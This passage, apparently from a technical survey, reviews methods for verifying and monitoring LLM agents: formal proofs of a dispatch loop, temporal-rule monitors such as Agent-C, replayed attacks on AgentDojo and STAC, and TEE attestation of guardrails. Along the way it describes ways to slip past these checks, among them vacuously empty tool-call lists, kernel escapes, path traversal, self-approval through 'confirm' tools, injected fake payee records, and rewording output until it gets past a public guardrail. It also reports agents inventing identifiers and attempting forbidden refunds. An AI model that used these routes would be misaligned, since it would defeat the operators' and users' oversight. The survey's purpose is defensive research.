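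These defences missed a serious failure. The document agent records the documents it reads, and each must be on a list of allowed documents. The template had fields for things like file reads and tool calls, but none for documents. With the barrier in place, the model treated each document as a tool call, so the template's rule about approved tools did restrict which documents the agent could read. With the barrier removed, the model identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was then true because there were no recorded tool calls. The specification passed all the checks and Dafny verified it, although it placed no restriction on documents.

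Moon and Varshney propose another check to confirm that each list a rule protects can contain something. Their experiment gives only limited support for the barrier. On the file-reading agent, where the template fitted, removing the barrier changed little and did not produce a trivial specification.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about events in a model of the framework. To apply it to the real world, Moon and Varshney assume "effect exclusivity", meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified loop. This is hard to ensure in Python. A PocketFlow node is ordinary Python code, so it could bypass the loop by opening a network connection itself.

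A flaw in the operating system could also let an agent escape the framework. Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, let programs gain extra privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. The proposed remedy is to run the verified framework inside a sandbox, which limits the damage from bugs beneath it. This is sensible, but engineers generally audit sandboxes rather than prove them correct. On a rented server, the owner would also need attestation that the verified version had loaded.

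Between the model and the loop there is also a parser, which turns the model's text into an `Action`, and some connecting code, which Dafny's manual says programmers must write by hand. A parser that misreads the model's request could make the assistant do something its owner didn't want. But it couldn't get a forbidden action past the loop, as long as the parser has no effects of its own.

The theorem also does not cover what the tools do. PocketFlow's verified policy checks a tool's name against a list, so if the list includes a tool that runs any shell command, the policy excludes very little. Moon and Varshney accept this and argue that framework authors should offer agents narrower actions. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) covers some of the code that their proof leaves out. Like their work, it treats the model as an adversary limited only by a typed interface,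 but it also analyses the scripts in an agent's "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and code.

The rules can also permit harmful actions. The email assistant needs `send_message` to reply, so that tool has to be on the approved list. The PocketFlow policy checks only the tool's name, so the assistant could then write to anyone. The theorem would allow a stricter rule, since a policy can also refer to a call's arguments and the system's state. Such a rule could require an approved recipient, or forbid sending mail after the assistant has read a message from outside the company, but it could not require that the summary be accurate. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and deception to other methods.

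The rule may also differ from what its author meant. In a path, `..` means "go up one folder", so `/srv/mail/../payroll` leads out of the mailbox. But if `StartsWith` compares paths character by character, as its name suggests, and no other code resolves the `..` first, this path passes the test. The proof would still be valid, because the path does start with `/srv/mail`.

The largest open question is whether the method works on the frameworks most developers use. Moon and Varshney say that the real engineering test will be interfaces with dozens of action types, and they name LangChain, a popular framework, as a next target. Li, Lattuada and colleagues (2022) observed that verifiers like Dafny work poorly on large systems that modify data in memory. Popular frameworks also change often, and after each change to the dispatch loop, someone would have to update the Dafny version and prove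 it again. The pipeline should reduce this work, but four runs on two small agents don't show whether it could keep up with the changes.

Moon and Varshney reply that this work grows as the framework grows, while methods that rely on the model's good behaviour become harder to justify as models grow more capable. This is an advantage for the loop itself but not for effect exclusivity, because a more capable agent is more likely to find a kernel flaw or a harmful combination of permitted tools.

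### Checking how agents fit together

A correct framework will still run a badly designed workflow. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) cites an analysis by Pan and colleagues of 1,642 execution traces, which attributed 44.2% of the problems to poor system design. The software presented in the 2026 paper looks for such problems while a developer is drawing the workflow. None of the ten agent platforms compared in that paper checks message formats, expected behaviour and coordination between agents before deployment.

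The developer assembles the workflow from reusable blocks, such as "observe", "assess", "plan" and "enforce". Each block specifies which messages it accepts and sends, and which stored facts it reads or changes. The software then tests the resulting graph of blocks against twelve rules.

One test case is a social network's moderation system. One agent examines posts, a second examines user complaints, a third combines their findings, and others update the account's record and decide on sanctions. The rules require the system to combine the evidence before it changes an account's trust score, or the same offence could count twice. A ban must pass through a single decision point, so that one observation can't trigger it directly. If a user reports a post, any sanction must apply to the post's author, not the user who reported it.

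Another rule requires that users can still appeal after a sanction. On Wikipedia, people may appeal by writing on a page, so a ban that stops someone from writing anywhere also stops the appeal. The ban changes the account's status, which later blocks the appeal, but it triggers no further step when it happens, so following the arrows from one step to the next would not reveal the flaw. The software can detect it because it records changes to stored facts separately from the order of steps.

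Flandre and colleagues tested the software on 48 workflows from three case studies. Half were correct, and the rest contained one to three deliberate errors. The software found every error and raised no false alarms. It also gave the right results on 168 variants in which the researchers restructured the graphs, for example by splitting one agent into two. But the researchers acknowledge that, because they planted errors that break their own twelve rules, these results show only that the software applies those rules correctly. It is unknown how many flaws it would find in real workflows.

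The design check and the PocketFlow proof find almost entirely different errors:

| Error | PocketFlow proof | Design check |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks for a file outside the workspace | The framework refuses | Doesn't look at individual requests |
| A bug lets the loop run an unapproved tool | Dafny rejects the loop | Doesn't look at the framework's code |
| A single complaint leads straight to a ban | No rule against it | Finds it |
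| A sanction hits the person who complained | No rule against it | Finds it |
| A banned user can't reach the appeal page | No rule against it | Finds it |
| A hidden instruction makes a moderator agent pass a harmful post | Doesn't judge content | Doesn't judge content |

A developer could move some of the design rules into the framework's policy. "No ban without an earlier decision" is a condition on events and state, so a verified framework could enforce it at every step. This wouldn't work for the appeal rule, which requires that appeals remain possible. The containment theorem shows only that the framework never takes a forbidden step, which would also be true of a framework that refused every action, including appeals.

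## Enforcing formal rules on each tool call

The rules that Moon and Varshney verified in PocketFlow mostly concern single requests, but many business rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a shop's agent must verify a customer's identity before showing an order, so a `get_order_details` call that is correct in one conversation can breach privacy in another. CaMeLoT checks such rules before execution, but it needs a complete plan, and a customer service agent usually learns what it has to do as the conversation goes on. A runtime monitor doesn't need a plan because it compares each proposed call with the calls already made.

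### A rule about order

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor of this kind called Agent-C. It keeps a trace that records each call's tool, arguments and output, along with relevant facts from the shop's database at the time of the call.

The approach was tested on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has to help while following a written policy. In one task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera, and the policy requires the agent to confirm her identity first. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge, looked up the order and told her the details without confirming who she was.

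Agent-C expresses the policy with a rule of the form Before(*P*, φ₁, *P*′, φ₂). Whenever the agent calls tool *P* in a way that satisfies φ₁, it must already have called tool *P*′ in a way that satisfies φ₂. In simplified form, the rule for orders is:

```
Before( get_order_details(order_id), True,
        find_user_id_by_email(any address),
        the lookup found a user
          and that user owns order_id
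          and order_id exists )
```

The monitor reads this as a statement about the numbered entries of the trace. For every entry *t* that is a call to `get_order_details`, there must be an earlier entry *t*′ < *t* in which the email lookup returned the order's owner. When the agent asks for Sofia's order, the answer depends on the trace:

| Trace so far | Result for `get_order_details` |
|---|---|
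| Empty | Block, because the agent has looked nobody up |
| A lookup that returned "user not found" | Block, because the lookup failed |
| A lookup that returned another customer | Block, because the order is not theirs |
| A lookup that returned Sofia Li | Allow |

The rule language has four other basic forms. `After` requires one call to be followed by another (for example, the agent must close every file it opens). `Seq` requires two calls in a given order, `Exists` requires at least one call of a certain kind, and `Forall` restricts the arguments of every call to a tool.

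### Checking a call as the model writes it

Agent-C translates the rules and the trace, including the proposed call, into logical formulas. It then uses the Z3 solver to find out whether the trace could continue in any way that satisfies all the rules. If τ is the trace with the new call added and Ψ is the set of rules, Agent-C allows the call only if

⟦τ⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧ is satisfiable

where the double brackets mean "translated into logic".

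The solver checks possible futures, so the monitor can block a call before any rule is broken. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and another forbids it to close `ledger`. Opening `ledger` breaks neither rule immediately, but no later sequence of calls could satisfy both, so Agent-C blocks the call. It also blocks a call if the solver doesn't reach an answer within two minutes.

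With an open-weight model, Agent-C can intervene while the model is writing. The model generates the tool's name and then the arguments, and Agent-C checks the type of each argument as it appears. The solver then checks the complete call. If the call fails, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and has the model generate another call. Companies that offer closed models do not expose the token probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the prompt, which the model sees at the next step.

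Backtracking uses fewer tokens than prompting again, and it gave better results in a test with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On retail tasks, the model generated an average of 359 tokens per step with backtracking and 600 without it, and its task completion rate was 42.1% with backtracking and 36.5% without.

### What the proofs cover

Kamath and colleagues prove two guarantees about Agent-C. First, if the trace obeys the rules and Agent-C releases another call, the extended trace can still satisfy the rules. Second, every run that ends normally has obeyed all of them.

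An agent can also stop before taking a required action, such as closing a file. The monitor cannot force the model to close the file, so Agent-C ends the run with an error status, and the second guarantee does not apply. Agent-C can therefore detect violations of rules about what must eventually happen, but it cannot always prevent them.

The proofs assume that the functions reading the database are correct and that no other process changes the data those functions read. The second assumption is doubtful in a real shop, where another agent or a clerk might alter an order between the check and the call. The customer also has to trust that the shop is running the monitor, though attested hardware could confirm this.

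Some of the rules are weaker than the policies they represent. In another τ-bench task, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to PayPal. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt but still tried to send the money to PayPal, and Agent-C blocked the refund. However, the formal rule accepts any payment identifier containing "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so the refund tool would have to check both.

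The authentication rule has a similar gap. It accepts any email address if the lookup returns the order's owner, and does not check that the customer supplied the address. An agent that guessed the address correctly, or found it elsewhere, would pass.

Some changes need the customer's consent, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool named `action_confirmed` that records it in the trace. The monitor checks the tool call but not the conversation, so a model could satisfy the rule by calling the tool without asking the customer.

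### Compliance and task success with Agent-C

In their main experiment, Kamath and colleagues ran each of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks three times. They measured how often the agent obeyed every rule, and how often it obeyed every rule and also completed the task, which they call utility.

| Model and tasks | Obeyed the rules without Agent-C | Obeyed and completed, without Agent-C | Obeyed and completed, with Agent-C |
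|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in 100% of runs. This is expected from the proofs, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation works. The gains in utility are more informative, because a monitor could comply perfectly by blocking everything.

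The researchers also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, and listed by hand the actions that would count as harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out harmful actions in 29.4% of the retail tasks without Agent-C, but no model did so in any task with it. The sample is small, but the proofs support the result for any harm that requires breaking a rule.

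AgentSpec, an earlier monitor that applies handwritten rules, usually did worse than Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, it reached 84.1% compliance and 37.4% utility. On airline tasks, its utility was 38.7%, slightly higher than Agent-C's, but it complied with the rules in only 79.3% of runs. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

### Amazon's policy layer

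Amazon sells a simpler form of runtime enforcement. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway outside the agent's code intercepts traffic between agents and tools and checks each request against policies. Customers can write the policies in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for permissions, or describe them in English for the system to convert.

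A Cedar policy specifies who may perform which action on which resource, and under what conditions, as Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove It, Part 2*. The gateway blocks any request that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids something always overrides one that permits it. Before deployment, automated reasoning checks the policies for mistakes, such as a policy that allows every request or one that has no effect.

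The article's example is a clinic's scheduling agent that may show patients only their own records, book appointments only in business hours and issue refunds only up to a limit. The article states that these limits hold however anyone prompts the agent and whatever bugs the clinic's code contains. They can hold only for requests that pass through the gateway. The article promotes the product and reports no test of the limits.

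As Amazon describes it, the gateway evaluates requests one at a time, so if the limit were $200, an agent could issue ten refunds of $199 unless another part of the system kept a running total. A clinic that wanted its agent to authenticate patients first would also have to record the authentication somewhere the policy could read it. Agent-C gets this information from its own trace.

### Replaying recorded attacks

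A monitor that reads the trace can check only what the trace records. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying recordings from existing benchmarks through MonPoly, an established monitor, without running any agents.

MonPoly's rules use metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that a rule can refer to particular items of data, such as each payee. "Metric" means that it can include time limits, such as consent within the past 24 hours. One of the rules in the study is

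□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ♦ approved(*a*))

where □ means "always" and ♦ means "at some earlier time". It requires approval before any destructive action. Four similar rules cover disabling protections, making payments, sending data out, and changing devices or settings.

Kekatos and colleagues applied the five rules to GPT-4o's runs on AgentDojo and to STAC, a collection of attacks that combine individually harmless calls into a harmful sequence.

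| Recordings | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless runs on AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

The false-alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a monitor with the AgentDojo rates would raise about 400 false alarms for each attack it caught. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules to select runs for human review, but at that ratio the reviewers would see almost only false alarms.

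The main problem was that the benchmarks lacked information the rules needed. AgentDojo's user sends one message and never replies, so the user cannot approve anything the agent proposes. STAC records an approval in only 6 of its 483 attacks, and neither benchmark records real times. Without approvals, the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, a result that a simple list of risky tool names would have matched.

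This is a limitation of the attack benchmarks, not of agent traces in general. Customers in τ-bench do reply, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs they gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench does not label attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

Even a recorded approval can be misleading. In one STAC attack, the agent calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then `delete`. The study's software counts a call to a tool with "confirm" in its name as an approval, so MonPoly raised no alarm. The agent had in effect approved its own action, as with `action_confirmed`.

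Kekatos and colleagues made better use of the history by replacing the payment rule with a more detailed one, which flagged a payment only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, this cut false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs but lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could also defeat the new rule by adding one line, formatted like an account record, to text the agent read. In 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged, this made the monitor accept the attacker's account as a known payee. The researchers fixed this by accepting payees only from responses to lookups the agent had made. The fix stopped the attack without reducing detection, although an attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still succeed.

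The five rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in about half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7%. A live monitor could have intervened at those points, but a recording cannot show what the agent would have done next.

### Measuring compliance and training for it

AgentLTL, a rule language for agent traces, allows a more gradual measure than "obeyed" or "broke a rule". Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give each rule a weight and define a trace's compliance as

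*C* = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

If the rules have a total weight of 5 and an agent breaks one rule of weight 1, it scores 0.8. Calculating the score doesn't require a language model as judge, but the result depends on the weights chosen by the rules' author.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven open-weight models on twelve kinds of procedure, using artificial tools that do arithmetic. The rules specified the whole procedure, including the required steps and their order. In one condition, block-and-warn, the monitor blocked a violating call and returned an explanation, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. In another, soft-block, the monitor ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

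Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rose from 0.596 to 0.867. The other two, which had already scored well, got slightly worse. Soft-block gave three models their lowest scores (three is the count in the paper's table, though its text has four), and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 0.831 to 0.724. Ending a run early leaves required steps undone, so strictly enforcing some rules can cause an agent to break others. With real tools, stopping early could also leave a transaction half finished.

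Neither compliance nor accuracy guaranteed the other. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of tasks correctly but had a compliance score of only 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance score of 0.874 but answered only 43.3% correctly.

The compliance score can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from a correct answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference solution. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and correct answers from 7.7% to 46.2%. Because the reward was mixed, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the compliance score. A score of 0.803 is far from a guarantee, so the trained model would still need a monitor, though the monitor should have to block it less often.

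### The verifier tax

Blocking a bad call is useful to the customer only if the agent then finds an acceptable way to do the job. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured this with the safe success rate:

SSR = (1/*n*) Σ *Rᵢ*(1 − *Vᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of runs. *Rᵢ* is 1 if run *i* completes the task and 0 otherwise, and *Vᵢ* is 1 if the run contains any violation and 0 otherwise. If 25 of 100 runs complete the task but 20 of those contain a violation, the ordinary success rate is 25% and the safe success rate is 5%.

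The study compared three agent designs on the same τ-bench tasks as Agent-C, using two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, for a total of 2,970 runs. In the plain design, the agent's calls ran without review. In the other two, the model first planned each step, and then a verifier reviewed the proposed call. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, not a formal monitor. In one design it had general instructions, and in the other it also had the policy's rules. After three rejections in a row, the agent's last proposal ran anyway.

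| Model and tasks | Success, plain | Safe success, plain | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet safe success stayed below 5% in every setting but one, where it reached 5.3%. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain one, and Sah and colleagues call this extra token use the verifier tax. This verifier greatly increased token use and added little safe success, but the study does not show that enforcement makes agents fail, because safe success was already close to zero without a verifier.

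Sah and colleagues blame poor recovery. They report that after nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and either repeated itself or stalled. In one airline task, however, the agent recovered after the verifier rejected its attempt to change a booking before checking the customer's identity. It then asked for identification and completed the task safely.

Their data also support other explanations. The most common violation was using an invented identifier, which occurred in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run with the plain design, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. A verifier would probably have approved this search, because it was prompted to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, but the scoring script counted invented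 identifiers as violations. This mismatch could explain how the verifier intercepted so many bad calls while almost every successful run was still unsafe. Letting the last proposal run after three rejections explains little, since it happened in only 28 runs.

The evidence on recovery is also limited. For GPT-OSS-20B, the finding that almost no retail runs succeeded after a safety rejection is based on three cases. In the designs with a verifier, runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither (both figures include unsafe successes). Most of the failures after a rejection may reflect how rarely these models complete the tasks at all.

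### Whether stronger models recover

Agent-C's results are more encouraging. Qwen3-8B with Agent-C obeyed the rules and completed the task in about 40% of runs, even though the model is smaller than either one in the verifier study. But the two studies measure safety differently. Agent-C's authentication rule would accept an invented identifier that happened to match the order's owner, while Sah and colleagues would count it as a violation. The studies also used different prompts and simulated customers.

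Agent-C's figures allow a rough estimate of recovery. If the monitor changes nothing in runs that would have obeyed the rules anyway, any gain in utility must come from runs that would otherwise have broken a rule.

| Model and tasks | Broke a rule without Agent-C | Gain in utility with Agent-C | Gain as a share of rule-breaking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 76.5% | 30.8 points | 40% |
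| Qwen3-8B, airline | 65.3% | 27.3 points | 42% |
| GPT-5, retail | 8.1% | 2.6 points | 32% |
| GPT-5, airline | 28.7% | 4.8 points | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 7.0% | 3.9 points | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 30.0% | 1.5 points | 5% |

By this estimate, recovery is common on retail tasks but rare for the two strongest models on airline tasks. The airline figures are fragile, since a gain of 1.5 points is less than one task in 50. The tasks on which these models broke rules may also have been the hardest, which they would have failed anyway. Still, the table gives no reason to assume that more capable models recover more often.

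The verifier study tested only two small models, and nobody appears to have replicated it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer frontier models. A test on current frontier models would need to separate the effect of a block from the difficulty of the task. Researchers could run the agent with a monitor that records violations without blocking them, then restart each run from the first violation with blocking turned on and measure how often the agent completes the task safely.

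The verifier tax would matter for current models if they often completed these tasks when unblocked but rarely found a compliant way to finish after a block, even where one existed. It would matter much less if most blocked runs ended in safe success and used only modestly more tokens. Fifty airline tasks would be too few to settle this, because each task changes the result by two percentage points.

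The scoring would also have to be independent of the monitor's rules. An auditor should check that identifiers came from the customer or a real lookup, and that the customer's words support each recorded approval. Otherwise, an agent that responded to a block by inventing a customer's consent would count as having recovered.

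## Proving with trusted hardware that a guardrail ran

Agent-C protects a shop's customers only if the shop runs it, and the customers can't see whether it does. The same is true of any guardrail on an agent that someone else operates. A developer who advertises a safety filter may have misconfigured it, weakened it to avoid false alarms or switched it off. Developers treat their prompts and settings as trade secrets, so users can't inspect the agent to find out. An outside auditor could inspect it, but a bot that answers strangers on several messaging platforms may have no auditor whom all its users trust.

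In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use remote attestation to fill this gap. The developer runs the agent with an open-source guardrail inside a TEE. The TEE signs a document showing that a given response passed through that guardrail, and the user can verify the document without seeing the agent.

### From a question to a signed answer

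In the paper's demonstration, a user of the messaging service Telegram asks a bot whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and wants proof that a guardrail checked the answer. The protocol involves these objects:

| Symbol | Meaning | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | Wrapper program that contains the guardrail | Everyone |
| *s* | The developer's agent | The developer |
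| *x* | The user's question | User and developer |
| *r* | The response, *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*) | User and developer |
| *m* | Measurement (hash) of *f* | Everyone |
| *d* | Hash(*x*, *r*), which ties the document to this exchange | User and developer |
| σ | Signed document containing *m* and *d* | User and developer |

It works in five steps:

1. The TEE loads *f* and records its measurement *m*.
2. The developer loads the private agent *s* into the running program.
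3. The user sends *x*. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail to what goes in and out of it, including any tool calls, and produces *r*.
4. The wrapper computes *d* and asks the TEE for a document that contains *m* and *d*. The TEE signs it with a key that the developer cannot reach.
5. The user receives *r* and σ.

The user then makes three checks. The signature must trace back to the company that runs the TEE platform. The measurement must equal the one she gets by building *f* from its published source code, or one computed by someone she trusts. And the hash of her question and the answer she received must equal *d*.

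The third check depends on the second. A hash of a question and an answer proves nothing by itself, since anyone can compute one. But once the user knows which program ran, she can read its code to confirm that it hashes the real question and the answer that came out of the guardrail. The wrapper has to be public so that she can do this.

The TEE in the demonstration was a Nitro Enclave from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, an enclave has separate measurements for the whole image file, for the operating-system kernel and startup code, and for the applications. The short attestation that the bot posts in the chat shows only the application measurement, so a careful user would request the full document and compare all three. She should also reject any document whose measurements are all zeros, because an enclave produces these in debug mode.

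The user might also want to know that the document is new. In the attestation procedure Bicakci describes, the person checking first sends a nonce, a number used only once, and the signed report must contain it, so an old report won't pass. The three checks above don't include a nonce, but AWS explains that a Nitro document carries a timestamp, so she can at least reject an old one.

### How the agent stays private

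The agent stays private because the TEE measures the wrapper before the developer loads the agent. As a result, *m* depends only on public code, and the developer can rewrite the agent's prompt without changing *m* or revealing the prompt.

The user therefore learns nothing about the agent itself. A bot instructed to give cautious advice and a bot instructed to recommend a token its developer owns can both produce valid proofs with the same measurement, and the guardrail is the only part of the protocol that might distinguish them. The conversation also isn't secret from the developer, since the bot often runs on the developer's own account.

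A private agent inside the enclave could also interfere with the guardrail. Jin and colleagues warn that the wrapper must have no flaw that lets the agent get around it, for example by running commands inside the enclave. They suggest letting the developer load only text, such as prompts. This keeps out the developer's own code, but the developer can still prompt the agent to use its tools, so the wrapper has to confine those too. Attestation can show that the wrapper is the published one, but showing that the agent can't get around it would take a proof about the wrapper's code, like the one for PocketFlow's dispatch loop.

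### Testing it with OpenClaw

Jin and colleagues built their prototype with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run many kinds of tool and answer messages for its owner. They placed a small server inside the enclave, between OpenClaw and its language model, GPT-5.1, and made the server OpenClaw's only route to a model. The server intercepts every input, output and tool call and applies the guardrail.

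The experiments used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to detect unsafe content, classified messages from ToxicChat, a collection of user conversations with chatbots. Loki, a fact-checking tool, extracted factual claims from the agent's answers to knowledge questions and searched the web to check them.

The researchers first simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times and the response shown to the user 100 times. The checks caught every attempt because the measurement didn't match, the signature was invalid or the hash was wrong. Any correct use of hashes and signatures would give this result, so it mainly shows that the software does what the protocol requires. The simulations didn't include a hostile agent trying to escape the wrapper or a developer trying to fool the guardrail.

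The enclave made everything somewhat slower:

| Step | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response to a ToxicChat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Response to a knowledge question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Signing took another 98 milliseconds, and the user's verification took 5. In total, an answer with a content check would take about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. Individual times varied a lot, so the percentages are rough, but the delay would hardly bother anyone in a chat.

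The enclave's effect on cost was larger. The prototype needed a server costing $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for one that can run an ordinary OpenClaw bot. Most of the difference comes from the memory a Nitro Enclave needs to hold the guardrail and its whole software environment. The monthly cost is about $138 instead of $7.50. A business could easily afford that for one bot, but a hobbyist might not find it worthwhile.

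The version on Telegram is weaker than the full protocol. Attestation is a skill that the agent can use when it chooses or when a user asks, and the hash leaves out the question *x*, so the signed document covers only the answer. A dishonest developer could privately ask the bot whether to eat all the leftovers, get a signed "Yes, all of it", and pass that on to the person asking about her savings. The full protocol prevents this because the hash of her question wouldn't match the one in the signed document.

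The bot's message in the demonstration also contains the line `tee_verified: true`. Any bot can print that line, with or without an enclave, so a user who checks only it has not verified anything.

### A valid proof of a bad answer

Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should read or advertise their proof as a proof of safety, and their measurements of the guardrails show why. Llama Guard had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe content, so it would miss 46 of every 100 unsafe items, and each of those could reach the user with a valid proof. Its precision was 0.59, so about four in ten of the items it flagged were harmless. Loki caught 81% of the non-factual items but also marked 39% of the factual ones as wrong.

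These scores come from ordinary test data, and a malicious developer could deliberately do more damage. Since the guardrail has to be public, the developer can run a private copy and try different wordings until misleading advice gets through. In the paper's example, a financial news agent publishes advice crafted this way and presents the proof to reassure its readers. The proof makes such an agent more dangerous if readers take it as an endorsement.

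Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails with a good record in research, benchmarks and adversarial testing. They expect most people to rely on the community's judgment, because few will evaluate a guardrail themselves. This seems right, but it means the attestation provides only as much assurance as the least reliable guardrail people will accept.

The prototype also relied on two important services outside the enclave. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, was on OpenAI's servers, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hosted models. The proof therefore shows that the wrapper sent the text to a service offering Llama Guard and acted on the reply, but not that the service ran Llama Guard. The wrapper can check that it has connected to the genuine service, but the user has to decide whether to trust that service.

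A company that hosts models could narrow this gap by attesting its own service. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside a TEE and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. A wrapper could check that attestation before sending anything. A developer could also host a small guardrail model in the enclave, but this would require a larger server and slow down answers.

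### Attesting a test result instead

A user might care less about the filter than about the model behind it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs to show that a reply came from a model that received a certain score in a safety test. Their design has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the TEE, the TEE makes a quantised version, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. It then signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
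2. **Audit.** The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE. It runs the audit code on the model with the auditor's test data and produces a single result *R*. A signed statement, published in a public log, binds *R* to the hashes of the model, the code and the data.
3. **Use.** A TEE loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. Each reply then comes with a signed statement that links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the reply.

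In the audit stage, the test can run inside the TEE without the model's owner and the auditor seeing each other's files. The owner doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the questions, because the owner could then train the model to answer them.

Compared with Proof-of-Guardrail, this fills one gap and leaves another:

| | Proof-of-Guardrail | Attestable audit |
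|---|---|---|
| What the user learns about a reply | It passed through this filter | It came from a model with this score |
| Is the model's identity attested? | No, if the model runs elsewhere | Yes |
| What can still go wrong | The filter misjudges the reply | The model behaves differently outside the test |

An audit certificate has all the weaknesses of the test it certifies, including the chance that the model recognised that it was being tested. The prototype's three benchmarks measured knowledge, summarising and toxic answers, none of which involves an agent's actions. A guardrail at least examines the model's actual reply. Jin and colleagues also consider guardrails more flexible, because a developer can adopt an established one without running a full audit.

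The preparation stage lets the owner audit the small version of a model and then deploy the large one, which adds the assumption that the two behave alike. The attestation shows that one derives from the other, but someone still has to judge whether that assumption holds. In the tests, a 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the full 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU). Toxic answers were about equally common, at 2.4% and 2.6%.

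Running the model inside the enclave was also slow, because Nitro Enclaves can't use a GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU. By the prices in their results, however, the 21.7 figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The researchers expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs that support confidential computing, though they did not test any. They also note that this support did not extend to several GPUs working together, which large models need.

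### Who has to be trusted

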